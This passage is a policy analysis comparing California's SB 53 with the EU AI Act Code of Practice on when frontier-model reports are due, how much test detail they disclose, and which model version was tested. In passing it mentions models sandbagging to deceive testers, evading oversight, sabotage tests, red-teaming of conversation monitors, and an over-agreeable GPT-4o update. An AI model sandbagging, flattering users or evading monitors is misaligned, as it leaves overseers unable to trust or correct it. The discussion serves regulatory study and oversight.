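2. The new model scores no higher than the reference model on relevant lightweight benchmarks, apart from a negligible margin of error or minor gains that do not materially increase the risk.
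3. The signatory knows of no other difference, such as weaker safeguards, that it could reasonably expect to increase the risk materially.

The signatory must leave a wide enough safety margin for measurement errors and for gaps in what it knows about the reference model.

A signatory with such a model can skip the six-monthly updates, the independent outside evaluation and the public summary. Measure 7.7 contains no exemption for these models, so the AI Office should still receive a Model Report when the signatory first places the model on the market.

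The exemption makes sense for small variants of a well-tested model, but the cut-off date also lets companies use some older models as reference models without ever having sent the AI Office a Model Report on them. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.1, for example, were both on the market before 10 July 2025, so Google and OpenAI could use them this way if they met the other conditions. If a reference model later loses its status, the signatory has six months to find another or complete the work it skipped. The model that relied on the exemption can stay on the market in the meantime.

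### No date for the public summary

Measure 10.2 requires signatories to publish a summary of a Model Report only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks, and it sets no deadline. A company could deliver its full report to the AI Office on launch day, publish the summary two months later and still argue that it had followed the Code. It could also decide that a summary was unnecessary.

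In practice, SB 53 may supply the missing publication date, since anyone in Europe can read a transparency report on a developer's website. OpenAI uses one process for both regimes and promises to publish details of its assessments in system cards or other reporting "when a model launches". But SB 53 covers only models above its threshold of 10^26 operations. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations would normally need a European Model Report, but neither SB 53 nor the EU Code would give the public a right to a report on launch day.

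### The four disputed releases under these rules

Neither rule applied when OpenAI, Google and xAI released the models that caused the disputes of 2025. If both had applied, and if each model had been covered and released in the EU on the same day as elsewhere, the deadlines would have looked like this:

| Release | Public report due under SB 53 | Last date for the Model Report, with the delay | What the company published |
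|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Research, February 2025 | Launch day | About three weeks after launch | System card, weeks after launch |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, 25 March | 25 March | 15 April | Six-page model card, 16 April |
| GPT-4.1, 14 April | 14 April | Early May | No system card |
| Grok 4, 9 July | 9 July | End of July | Model card, 20 August |

Under SB 53, all four reports would have been late or missing, even those delayed only briefly. The comparison with the EU Code is less exact, because a Model Report contains much more than the cards that Google and xAI eventually published. Google's six-page card came a day after even the extended deadline. But if Google's tests before release amounted to a full assessment, it might have been able to send the AI Office a proper report on time, though the public would not have known whether it did.

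Deep Research raises the question of what counts as a new model, because OpenAI launched it as a product, while SB 53's reporting duty applies to the underlying model. OpenAI built Deep Research on an early version of o3, which it did not release separately until April, so the February launch should have counted as deployment of a new model. If OpenAI had instead added a search tool to a model already in use, whether it had to publish a report would have depended on its own test for substantial modification.

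#### Is an "experimental" release a deployment?

Under SB 53, Google would probably have owed a report when it released Gemini 2.5 Pro, even though it labeled the model "experimental". Google made the model available for public use, and most people used it to get answers to their own questions rather than to test it.

Google's best argument would have been that it released the model mainly to have people evaluate it. The evaluation exception refers to the "primary purpose" of the access, and companies do learn from experimental releases. But almost every product launch produces feedback, so this reading would let a developer avoid the deadline by calling the model "experimental". A court or the attorney general would have good reason to reject this reading, though the wording does not completely rule it out.

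The AI Act has a similar exception. As METR notes, the Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". The exception therefore ends when the developer places the model on the market, which can include offering a free preview through its commercial services.

Even if the experimental version had counted as a deployment, SB 53 would have required new reports on the "preview" and general availability versions only if Google considered them substantially modified. The British lawmakers had asked Google to go further and report on every future release.

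#### Is a model covered if it is not at the frontier?

OpenAI's argument that GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model" would fail under SB 53, which defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The law requires a report for models above that threshold, and only those, regardless of how they perform compared with other models.

OpenAI would have had more room to argue in Europe. A model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed to have systemic risk, but the Act links that risk to capabilities that "match or exceed" those of the most advanced models. OpenAI could have tried to rebut the presumption by showing that GPT-4.1 was much less capable than those models.

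OpenAI could also have claimed that GPT-4.1 was similarly safe to an earlier model. GPT-4o would have been a poor comparison, because OpenAI advertised GPT-4.1 as more capable. The model behind Deep Research might have worked better if OpenAI had already sent the AI Office a report on it. OpenAI would then have had to show that GPT-4.1 scored no higher on relevant benchmarks and had no difference that materially raised the risk. The claim it made to reporters, in one sentence, was a much less demanding version of this. If OpenAI had succeeded, it would not have needed an outside evaluation or a public summary, so the public might still have had no report to read.

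#### Could an outsider tell that a model passed 10^26 operations?

Usually not with confidence. One common method of estimating training compute multiplies the number of parameters in a model by the number of tokens (pieces of text) it trained on, and then by six:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Another method starts from the hardware:

operations ≈ chips × operations per second per chip × share of that speed achieved × seconds of training

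Suppose a company trains a model on 100,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations per second, and achieves 40% of that speed. Together they perform 4 × 10^19 operations per second and pass the threshold of 10^26 operations after about 29 days, so a five-week run would exceed it but a three-week run would not. An outsider who knew the size of the data centre but not the length of the run could not tell whether the model had crossed the threshold.

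SB 53 also counts the computing used for fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for good results) and other material modifications to an earlier model. Outsiders often know even less about these stages than about the main training run. The statute does not specify whether to count the computing used when a larger model produces training data for a smaller one. That could matter for cheaper models that learn from a company's best model.

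*Landmark laws for AI transparency*, by Shen and Lim, plots estimates of the computing used to train AI models, made by the research group Epoch AI, against the SB 53 threshold. The models labelled on the chart include Grok 4, but not Gemini 2.5 Pro or GPT-4.1. Such estimates can help a regulator decide where to look, but a developer can dispute them with internal figures that outsiders do not have.

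A missing report is hard to interpret under SB 53, because the law does not require a developer to publish a model's training compute or to announce that a model falls below the threshold. A company that released a model without a report in 2026 might have broken the law, or it might not have been required to publish one. In the EU, a provider must notify the Commission when its model meets the condition for systemic risk, so at least the regulator should know which models are covered.

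xAI would have faced a further question about its size. Only a large frontier developer must summarise its risk assessments in the transparency report, and xAI was a young company in 2025. But SB 53 adds together the revenue of companies under common control, so the sales of Elon Musk's social network X could have helped to put xAI over the $500 million line.

By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the law's definitions, including the threshold. It has to consider whether people other than the developer can verify which models and companies are covered. The department cannot change the threshold itself; legislators would have to pass another law. An earlier version of the bill would have let the attorney general adjust the definition of a covered developer by regulation, but legislators removed this power, according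 to an analysis for the California State Assembly.

### Models used only inside the company

A developer can use a powerful model for months before releasing it, for instance to write code or run experiments. SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to send OES a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from this internal use, but it does not require a public report on the unreleased model. The summary is due every three months, or on "another reasonable schedule" that the developer chooses and communicates to OES in writing.

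The deadline depends on the calendar, so the developer does not have to alert OES when it starts using a new model. Suppose a company sends a summary on 1 March and starts using a more capable model for its own research the next day. OES might not hear about that model until June. The public would get a transparency report only if the company later deployed the model. OES must publish annual figures on critical safety incidents from 2027, but the statute does not require it to include anything from the internal-use summaries.

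How much OES learns also depends on how much the company assesses, because a company can summarise only the assessments it makes. A developer must describe in its framework how it manages catastrophic risk from internal use, "including" the risk that a model gets around its overseers. OpenAI writes that its framework covers internally deployed models "in some cases", for risks from circumventing oversight. That appears narrower than the statute, which gives evasion of oversight as one example. An employee who misused an unreleased model to plan a cyberattack would create a different risk. OpenAI may assess such risks under its separate Preparedness Framework, and SB 53 would then require it to summarise those assessments as well.

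The Code does not require a Model Report for a model that a company keeps internal, because the company has not placed it on the market. The AI Office may still get some warning of such models from the reports on released ones. In those reports, a signatory must describe in general terms how it plans to develop the released model over the next six months, and how future versions and more advanced models may differ from its current ones.

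### Punctuality in 2026

METR's comparison, updated in July 2026, gives the deadlines under both regimes but does not record whether developers met them for particular models. OpenAI's promise to publish at launch is evidence of what it intends, but readers have to check each release to see whether it published on time.

For California, outsiders can do much of this work. A transparency report must give the model's release date, which they can compare with the day the report appeared online. SB 53 does not require the report to show its own publication date, so they may need a dated announcement or an archived copy of the web page. They should also check that the report was complete on launch day, since a large frontier developer that published a short page on time and added the risk assessments weeks later would be late.

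Outsiders can't check whether a Model Report was on time unless the company or the AI Office reveals when it arrived. The public system card would look the same whether the signatory delivered the report on launch day, used the 15-day delay or missed the deadline. Internal-use summaries are even harder to track, because a developer can agree its own schedule with OES and the public may not know when the next one is due.

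## What a report must say about the tests, and who may read it

SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments but lets them choose how much detail to include, so a report published on launch day can still contain very little information. The Code requires much more detail from signatories, including samples of the model's answers, but almost all of it goes to the AI Office, where the public cannot read it.

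### The content rule in SB 53

The rule is short. Under section 22757.12(c)(2), in the text that AGORA reproduces, a large frontier developer must include in its transparency report summaries of:

- the assessments of catastrophic risk that it made under its own safety framework;
- the results of those assessments;
- the extent to which third-party evaluators took part;
- any other steps it took to meet the framework's requirements for that model.

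Frontier developers with less revenue, for example $400 million, do not have to include any of this. Their reports can omit safety tests and give only basic product information, such as the release date, supported languages, intended uses and a way to contact the company.

The content of a large developer's report depends heavily on its framework. A company that plans few assessments in its framework will have few to summarise. But the statute also requires large developers to comply with their own frameworks, so one that promised in its framework to publish its prompts or its comparisons with experts would have to do so.

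The definition of catastrophic risk narrows the subject further by excluding risks from information that people could find in substantially similar form somewhere other than a foundation model. A developer could therefore argue that the reporting duty doesn't cover a test of textbook virology. That argument would be harder to make for a test of whether the model can help a novice rescue a failed experiment.

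### How much a summary can leave out

Suppose a company gives its model 200 questions about why laboratory work with viruses goes wrong. With one attempt at each question and no internet access, the model answers 48% correctly. The company then adds a search tool and allows five attempts per question, counting a question as correct if any attempt succeeds. The score rises to 66%. A group of virologists averages 52% on the same questions.

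The company could truthfully write that the model scored below experts in one run, or that it scored above them in the other. SB 53 does not require it to publish the prompts, the tools, the number of attempts, the scoring method or the experts' score, though any of these could change what a reader concludes.

**Attempts.** A model with a 30% chance of answering each question correctly on every independent attempt has a 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%, chance of at least one correct answer in five. Real gains are usually smaller, because a model that lacks a piece of knowledge will keep failing the same questions. Allowing five attempts is fair if the user can recognise the right answer. Otherwise, it overstates how well the model would serve that user.

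With 200 questions, chance alone could plausibly move a score of 48% by about seven percentage points in either direction, so the single-attempt result does not clearly show a difference between the model and the experts.

The AI Security Institute cites research in which better elicitation, such as improved prompts and tools, raised a model's performance as much as five to twenty times more training compute would have.

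**Scoring.** In automated tests, another AI model often grades the answers, according to guidance from NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes. A grader that requires an exact match with the answer key will give a lower score than one that accepts any workable solution.

**Expert baseline.** Without a comparison with experts, a reader can't tell whether 48% is alarming. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that researchers have found frontier models better than PhD-level experts at helping to develop virology protocols, so this comparison can matter a great deal when judging biological risk.

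The statute's ban on misleading statements gives readers some protection. A company that published the 48% and hid the 66% might violate the ban, especially if it used the lower figure to argue that the model was safe. But the attorney general would first have to learn about the second run, and the company would have a defense if it had made the statement reasonably and in good faith.

SB 53 adds that developers are "encouraged, but not required" to match or exceed industry best practices in these disclosures, but it doesn't specify what those practices are. In the bill's opening findings, legislators called for "standardized, and objective reporting", but the law prescribes no format or minimum set of facts about a test. CSET suggests that the Code's safety chapter may shape expectations of developers worldwide. If so, it could influence what counts as best practice in California, though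 following it there would still be optional.

### Redactions and omissions

A developer may redact its published documents where necessary to protect trade secrets, its own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe the character of each redaction and justify it in the published version, as far as it can without defeating the redaction's purpose. It must keep the unredacted information for five years.

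This is a sensible rule, but a developer can often avoid it by writing a shorter summary. The company in the example must explain itself if it blacks out the phrase "five attempts". If it never mentions the number of attempts, it has probably not redacted anything, so this rule does not require it to explain the omission or keep the information. Readers can see a redaction and ask about it, but they have no way to notice that the summary omits a second run.

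The statute does not require the developer to send OES an unredacted copy of the transparency report, and the confidential summaries OES receives cover only internal use.

### What the AI Office receives

Measure 7.3 of the Code, in the safety chapter by Samwald and colleagues, is much more specific. The Model Report must include all evaluation results that are relevant to understanding the model's systemic risks, with a description of:

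- how the signatory ran each evaluation, and the tests and tasks in it;
- how it scored the answers;
- how it elicited the model's abilities;
- how the scores compare with human baselines, where applicable, and across model versions and test settings.

Under the last item, the report would include both scores in the virology example, because one attempt without tools and five attempts with a search tool are different settings.

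The report must also contain at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Random choice stops a company from picking flattering examples, and real answers let an official see whether the model refused, misunderstood the question or lost marks to a faulty grader. But if something had gone wrong in 10% of the answers, five random samples would include at least one of them only about 41% of the time (1 − 0.9⁵), while fifty would do so more than 99% of the time. The AI Office can ask for a "sufficiently large number" of further samples, and it probably should for any important evaluation.

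For tests in which a model works through a long task, the signatory must add any record of the model's steps that materially informs its view of the risk, even if that record is not in the random sample. It must also report its estimates of each risk, explain its assumptions about how people will use the model, and compare the risk when safeguards are in place to the risk from the fully elicited model.

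Signatories still have some discretion, because they make the initial decision about which results are "relevant". A company might leave out a pilot test that produced a worrying score and say that the method was immature. Measure 10.1 makes such an omission harder to defend, because it requires signatories to keep detailed descriptions of the evaluations they ran under the chapter, including the results, for at least ten years after the model reaches the market, and to provide them if the AI Office asks. Small and medium-sized companies may give less detail in the Model Report itself.

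Unlike California's transparency report, a Model Report may contain only the redactions that national security laws require. A signatory cannot cite trade secrecy to withhold its prompts from the AI Office. The Office must handle the information under the confidentiality rules in Article 78 of the AI Act.

The AI Act does not contain this list. A non-signatory such as Meta must still provide its evaluation results on request, but it has not committed to providing five random samples.

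### What counts as a good test

The Code also sets standards for the tests themselves, which SB 53 does not. Appendix 3.1 requires evaluations to have three qualities, which the glossary explains.

*Internal validity* means the results are as accurate as possible within the test setting. A signatory can show this with a large enough sample, repeated runs under different conditions, or steps to keep the test questions out of the training data. In the virology example, the company might check whether any of the 200 questions were in the model's training data, and have two experts grade the answers without telling them whether a person or a model wrote each one.

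*External validity* means that the results are a good guide to the model's behaviour outside the test. Answering written questions about a failed virus culture is quite different from growing a virus in a laboratory. A signatory can document such differences so that officials don't read a score of 66% as a novice's chance of succeeding there.

*Reproducibility* means that others can get consistent results with the same data, code and conditions. Under the Code, developers can show this in several ways, including independent reproduction or securely releasing enough test data, code and documentation to the AI Office. A test can therefore count as reproducible even if no researcher outside the company and the Office has been able to repeat it.

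Appendix 3.2 requires signatories to use state-of-the-art elicitation techniques, which can include fine-tuning the model, and to reduce the risk that the model deceives testers, for instance by deliberately underperforming (sandbagging). Their testing must at least match the efforts of likely misusers in the scenario being assessed and the tools the model will have in normal use. If the scenario involves a patient biology graduate with a search engine, the run with one attempt and no internet access would be too weak to rely on.

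Appendix 3.4 of the Code suggests giving testers at least 20 business days for most risks and methods. It also calls for enough engineering support to find software bugs and refusals that artificially lower a score. The testers should understand both the risk and the technology, and a doctorate or three years of relevant work would be one sign of that expertise.

The Code requires "state of the art" elicitation, which it defines as going beyond best practice. This is more than California even encourages, since SB 53 refers to industry best practices. The Code's standards apply to the full assessment before release and any later repeats of it, but not to the lighter tests that a signatory runs periodically during development.

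Even tests that meet all these requirements have limits. The *Singapore Consensus* warns that current tests are "not yet sufficient to rule out a given harmful capability or behaviour". Finding a dangerous ability in a well-run evaluation is strong evidence that the model has it, but finding nothing is weaker evidence that the ability is absent. The AI Office therefore needs to know how hard the testers tried to find it.

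### The public summary under the Code

Measure 10.2 requires a summary "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risks. The summary must describe the assessment results and the safeguards at a high level. The signatory may remove anything that would weaken those safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information.

The measure does not specify who decides whether publication is necessary. A company could argue that it never is, because the AI Office already has the full report and can use it to assess the risk. Critics could answer that outside scientists often find flaws in tests, so publication nearly always helps to assess the risk. The measure's wording is consistent with both readings. According to the European Commission, signatories have set up a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, to promote a coherent application of the Code, which would be a natural place to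 settle the question.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) explains that the Code could not make public disclosure compulsory because the AI Act requires little of it from model developers. Its writers are well placed to know, since Rishi Bommasani, one of the leaders of the Index, also helped write the Code. Signatories can still publish more than the Code requires. Measure 7.7 mentions a publicly accessible link as one way to deliver the Model Report, so a company could meet its duty to the AI Office by putting the whole document online.

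### One evaluation under both regimes

The table applies both sets of rules to the invented virology test and assumes that an outside laboratory repeated part of it. "Regulator-only" means the company must give the item to the AI Office but need not publish it.

| Item | SB 53 | The Code, for a signatory |
|---|---|---|
| An assessment of biological risk took place | Public | Regulator-only, or public in outline if "necessary" |
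| The 200 questions | Not required | Regulator-only, as a description with some examples |
| Scores of 48% and 66% | Public as a summary of results; exact figures not required | Regulator-only, or public in outline if "necessary" |
| Scoring method | Not required | Regulator-only |
| Experts' average of 52% | Not required | Regulator-only |
| One attempt or five | Not required | Regulator-only |
| Prompts and search tool | Not required | Regulator-only |
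| Sample answers | Not required | Regulator-only, at least five |
| Part played by the outside laboratory | Public as a summary | Regulator-only |

California has no "regulator-only" entries because the state does not collect test details on released models. If a company leaves the number of attempts out of its public report, California officials don't receive it either. In the EU, officials would receive nearly all the details of the test, but the Code does not guarantee that the public would see any of them.

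A company covered by both regimes could therefore publish one paragraph under SB 53 and send a hundred pages to the AI Office. Someone who read only the paragraph might learn that the company tested for biological risk and judged the result acceptable, but not that the model outperformed the experts in one of the runs.

### Should companies publish more?

Companies have good reasons to keep some of these items private. A published answer that correctly explains how to rescue a failed virus culture could help an attacker. A full account of the elicitation could also be dangerous, since the Code expects testers to match the methods of likely misusers. Published questions can end up in the training data of later models, which then score well from memory. A private test set may also have cost a lot to build, and rivals could copy it.

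Wan and colleagues suggest that developers also have a commercial reason not to report risks. Good results on capability tests help sell a model, they write, while reporting risks could make customers harmed by those risks more likely to sue.

Safety and trade secrets are strong reasons to withhold the questions, the sample answers and the most effective prompts, but weak reasons to withhold most of the other items in the table. Nobody can make a weapon from knowing that a test had 200 questions, that the model had five attempts at each, or that experts averaged 52%, and a competitor would learn little from it. But a reader could use these facts to interpret the score.

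Companies' disclosures on another sensitive subject, protecting model weights from theft, suggest that they can often publish an outline safely. Anthropic and Google cite security as a reason for withholding some information, but Wan and colleagues found that both had published enough about these protections to earn the Index's point for them. Wan and colleagues judged that disclosing this much would weaken security little, if at all.

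California's redaction rule also weakens the case for requiring so little detail about the tests. The enacted law doesn't require developers to report the number of attempts, the tools or the expert baseline, but legislators could have required all three and let developers redact anything dangerous with an explanation. The July version of the bill was closer to this, since it would have made developers describe how far outsiders could reproduce their assessments.

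Because the European report is confidential, it can contain evidence that companies would reasonably keep private. For example, a Model Report describes how the signatory protects its model from theft and how it plans to develop the model further. If the whole report had to be public, companies would probably make it much vaguer. But the AI Office may be the only reader outside the company and its contractors, so a flaw that the Office's staff miss may go unnoticed.

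The best compromise would probably be for developers to publish the basic facts about each test and send the hazardous material to a regulator, but neither regime requires this.

### What companies disclose in practice

The 2025 Index scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no questions about what they disclose, covering each company's flagship model as of May 2025. The average score was about 41, down from 58 the year before. Part of the fall may come from the questions, since only nine of the 100 stayed the same and some became stricter. Few of them concern safety tests, and the results on those were poor:

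| What the company disclosed | Companies, out of 13 |
|---|---|
| Results of capability evaluations | 12 |
| Risk thresholds | 7 |
| Outside parties it contracts with to evaluate risk | 5 |
| Results of risk evaluations, at release | 4 |
| Tests of how well its safeguards work | 3 |
| Code and prompts to reproduce its capability evaluations | 2 |
| Code and prompts to reproduce its risk evaluations | 1 |
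| Overlap between training data and test questions | 0 |

AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI were the four companies that reported risk results at release. Google, assessed on Gemini 2.5, did not. Only IBM published enough for outsiders to repeat its risk evaluation. IBM set a good example, but doing the same would be harder for the largest developers. IBM estimated the total cost of its 8-billion-parameter Granite 3 model at $10 million, so the model almost certainly falls far below the compute thresholds in both regimes, and its answers are less likely to contain anything hazardous.

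Signatories of the Code scored 11.2 points higher on average than the other companies. Wan and colleagues do not attribute the gap to the Code. The Commission published the Code midway through their work, penalties under the AI Act were not yet in force, and the Act requires little public disclosure. Most of the gap came from topics such as usage policies, which have little to do with safety tests. Companies that were already more open may have been more willing to sign.

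The groups are also too small to support much of a conclusion, with eight signatories (including xAI) and five other companies. Leaving out IBM, which scored 95, would cut the gap to about four points, while leaving out AI21 Labs, a non-signatory that scored 66, would widen it to about 19. Three of the eight signatories and one of the other five companies earned the point on the question about risk results at release.

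Wan and colleagues did find one sign that the Code had affected what companies write. Google added harmful manipulation to its safety framework, which matches one of the four risks that the Code requires every signatory to assess.

Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares what eight developers published about elicitation with the requirements of Appendix 3.2. According to its entry for Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic reported some results on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks as "pass@5", meaning success in at least one of five attempts. So at least one large developer has published the number of attempts in a sensitive field, although SB 53 does not require this.

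In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) collected more than 100,000 published results on ordinary benchmarks for 5,816 models and checked whether each came with basic settings such as the prompt template and the maximum answer length. They found that 96.5% of the results lacked at least one setting needed to reproduce them. When a developer and a third party had both reported a result, the third party gave these settings 16.6% of the time and the developer never did. (Anka Reuel was a vice-chair of one of the groups that wrote the Code's safety chapter.)

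This evidence is about reporting habits in general, and system cards may do better or worse. Some settings may also have been lost when contributors copied results into the database. But the project supports the case for a second reader. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a result. Where several organisations had reported scores for the same measurement, Reuel and colleagues found that the scores differed by more than their 5% threshold in about half of the cases.

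## Which version of the model was tested

The version of a model that developers test often differs from the one they release. Many of these differences are good practice or hard to avoid, but they mislead readers when a developer reports a score for "the model" without mentioning them. SB 53 doesn't require developers to name the tested version. The Code comes close to requiring it, but only in the confidential report to the AI Office.

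### How tested and released versions differ

Developers save copies of a model, called checkpoints, during training. They often have to test one of these because the final model does not exist yet. The Code suggests giving testers 20 business days, so a company that does this has to start weeks before launch. Early testing also leaves time to add safeguards if the results are worrying. But if later training makes the model more capable and nobody repeats the important tests, the report will understate the risk. The developer can reduce this problem by running a shorter set of tests on the final version and reporting whether the scores changed.

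Developers deliberately make a helpful-only version different from the released model, so that it rarely refuses requests. Attackers sometimes get past the released model's refusals, so the helpful-only version's score is a better guide to what they could obtain, though a poor guide to what an ordinary user would get.

Refusals can change a score considerably. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) reports that on one set of biology questions, the older GPT-5.2-Thinking refused or deliberately held back part of its answer 30% of the time, which OpenAI says made its score appear to dip. When OpenAI decides whether a model has reached a risk threshold, it counts such responses as successes. If a model answers 50 out of 100 questions correctly, gets 20 wrong and refuses 30, its score could be 50% or 80%, depending on whether the developer counts refusals as failures or successes.

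Developers also put safeguards around a model, such as a second model that monitors conversations and blocks dangerous ones. Testers should switch these off to measure what the model can do, and leave them on to measure how well the safeguards work. A test of the safeguards also has to use the settings that customers will get. If a company tests a strict filter and then loosens it before launch because it blocks too many harmless requests, the published result overstates the protection in the released product.

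Tools and computing time can change a score even when the model's weights stay the same. OpenAI turned off web browsing for one test on laboratory protocols so that its coding models could not look up the answers. All the models scored below the median expert's 42%. This was a sensible way to measure what the models knew, but someone using a model with web access might get more help than the scores suggest.

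In one set of hacking tests, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) limits models to 2.5 million tokens per task so that it can compare them over time. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, scores under this limit understate what the models can do. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks on every attempt within the limit, and the sixth on every attempt once AISI removed the limit.

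A developer can also change a model after release without changing its name. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, found that it had become too agreeable, and reversed the change within four days. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (Ristea and Mavroudis, 2026) points out that users could not tell which version they had. Researchers who had tested the model a few days earlier could not know whether their findings still applied.

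Ristea and Mavroudis also studied a code that OpenAI attaches to responses to identify the setup that produced them. They collected 69,600 observations across six model names over two months. None of the names consistently led to the same setup, even those with a fixed date. A customer who asks for a dated version therefore can't be sure of getting exactly what the testers had. But a setup can include hardware and serving software as well as the model, so a change in setup doesn't show that the model became more dangerous.

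Updates like these are normal, and many make a model safer. The problem is that people keep applying the old test results to the updated model when it has the same name.

### Two checkpoints of Claude Mythos Preview

AISI's tests of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with strong hacking abilities, show why the checkpoint matters. AISI built a simulated corporate network called "The Last Ones", where a model has to carry out a 32-step attack, from exploring the network to taking it over. AISI estimates that the attack would take a person about 20 hours.

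In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that the model completed The Last Ones, a simulated attack, in 3 of 10 attempts and got through 22 steps on average. It did not complete a second simulation, Cooling Tower. In May, AISI reported that a newer checkpoint of the model had completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. AISI concluded that estimates of the most advanced capabilities can change meaningfully without a new model release.

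In April, AISI did not say which checkpoint of Claude Mythos Preview it had tested. Its results probably did not apply to the version Anthropic released on 7 April, though a reader could easily have assumed they did, because AISI described the model as "announced on 7th April". According to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), two versions shared the name: an early internal checkpoint and a much stronger one that Anthropic gave to selected organisations that day. Epoch AI treats AISI's newer checkpoint as the released version. If that is right, AISI's April figures described a weaker model than the one those organisations already had.

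The shared name also confused a public debate about whether Mythos Preview was better than GPT-5.5. Some of the benchmark results people cited came from the early checkpoint, which was very close to GPT-5.5. Epoch AI found that sceptics "weren't necessarily wrong", because they were talking about a different version.

Ten attempts per checkpoint are too few to establish that the rise from 3 successes to 6 reflects a real difference. If nine successes fell at random among the twenty attempts, the two groups of ten would differ by three or more successes about 37% of the time (a two-sided p-value of 0.37 by Fisher's exact test, a standard method for small samples). Researchers usually want that figure to be below 5%. If AISI had found the same success rates over 40 attempts with each checkpoint, it would have been about 1%.

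The Cooling Tower results make it more likely that the improvement was real. If the first checkpoint also had ten attempts at that simulation, an exact test combining both simulations gives a p-value of about 0.07. Epoch AI's wider comparison, across about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks, also suggests an improvement. The newer checkpoint was probably more capable, but AISI's attempts on The Last Ones can't show by how much.

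A report therefore needs to give both the version and the number of attempts. For an invented model, a good label might read:

> We tested a checkpoint saved on 2 March, before the final safety training. It was a helpful-only version, tested with outside filters off. The model had access to a command line and web search, and could use up to 100 million tokens per attempt. It completed 3 of 10 attempts. We did not repeat the test on the released version.

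This takes five short sentences, and none of it would help an attacker.

### Does SB 53 require the version?

In the text that AGORA reproduces, SB 53 does not require developers to disclose which version of a model they tested. A developer's transparency report must give the model's release date, but it need not give the name or date of the tested checkpoint or say which safeguards were on. A large frontier developer's summaries must cover catastrophic risks "from the frontier model".

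Those words could mean the model the developer is deploying, in which case results from an old checkpoint might not count. But the statute separately mentions a "substantially modified version of an existing frontier model", which suggests that a lightly modified version is still the same model. A company could therefore argue that testing a near-final checkpoint counts as testing the frontier model. That would be harder to argue if the model was trained for several more months after the test.

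SB 53 requires developers to publish a new transparency report when they substantially modify an AI system, and to justify changes to their safety frameworks. Ristea and Mavroudis overstate this duty when they write that developers must disclose and justify any "substantial modification" to a system.

The ban on misleading statements could apply if a company published an early checkpoint's low score and hid the final version's higher score. But if the company never tested the final version, it could argue that it relied on the earlier score reasonably and in good faith. The good-faith exception may favour a company that tests less, unless that company had good reason to expect the score to change a lot.

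A large frontier developer could also bind itself by promising in its safety framework to test the final version or to name the tested version in its reports.

### Versions in the Code

Samwald and colleagues explain in the glossary to the Code's safety chapter that one model can have many versions, with different fine-tuning, tools or safeguards. For risk assessment, "model" generally means all the versions that together create the risk. These include the most advanced versions, their counterparts with few or no safeguards, and any widely used version. A signatory therefore can't assess only its best-protected version and treat the result as covering the whole model.

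In the EU Code of Practice's comparisons between models, "model" means a single version. A signatory therefore can't combine the lowest scores from several versions to claim that a new model is "similarly safe or safer" than an older one.

Under Appendix 3.4 of the Code, testers should have adequate access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards, such as a helpful-only version if one exists. After release, a signatory must also give an adequate number of outside evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market and to its counterpart with the fewest safeguards, unless the model is similarly safe or safer for the risk in question (Measure 3.5).

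Measure 7.1(3) requires the signatory to describe to the AI Office the versions that are in use, on the market or about to reach it, and how their safeguards and risks differ. Measure 7.3(1)(e) covers what the signatory tells the Office about how scores compare across versions.

None of these provisions expressly requires a signatory to name the version behind every result, but in most cases complying with them means doing nearly that. A signatory can't compare scores across versions without identifying which score belongs to which version. The Code also requires evaluations to be reproducible, which isn't possible without knowing which version was tested.

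The requirement is weakest when a signatory tests only one early checkpoint. Measure 7.1(3) covers versions that are in use or on their way to the market, so the signatory might leave out a checkpoint that it tested and then replaced. It would have no second set of scores to compare, and might describe the test in detail but say only that it tested "the model". The Code requires a version number and a date for each update to a Model Report, but these identify the report, not the model. Leaving out the checkpoint would be hard to reconcile with the Code's recitals, in which signatories agree to interpret their commitments in light of the aim of assessing and reducing systemic risk. The AI Office could also ask which checkpoint the signatory tested.

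The public would probably see little of this information, because a signatory can leave the model versions out of any summary it publishes. For example, a company could tell the AI Office that its biology score came from a checkpoint six weeks older than the released model, then publish its conclusion without that detail.

### Version labels in a 2026 system card

Developers can name versions voluntarily. In its system card for GPT-5.3-Codex, published in February 2026, OpenAI gave a lot of detail about tools and attempts but much less about the exact version:

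| Test | Version | Safeguards | Tools and effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's professional-level hacking challenges | "GPT-5.3-Codex" | Not stated | Common hacking tools; 16 attempts per challenge |
| OpenAI's simulated networks | "GPT-5.3-Codex" | Not stated | 16 attempts per scenario; one success counts as a pass |
| Hacking tests by Irregular, a security company | "Near-final, representative version" | Approval prompts and isolation off; refusal training not stated | Web search, very high reasoning setting, up to 1,000 turns; several attempts, number not stated |
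| Sabotage tests by Apollo Research, which studies deception in AI | "Near-final, representative version" | Not stated | Average of best-of-10 scores |
| Attempts by hired testers to defeat the conversation monitor | GPT-5.2-Thinking at first, GPT-5.2-Codex by the end | Monitor on | 3,526 hours |
| AISI's attempt to defeat the safeguards | "GPT-5.3-Codex", early access | Monitor on | About 10 hours |

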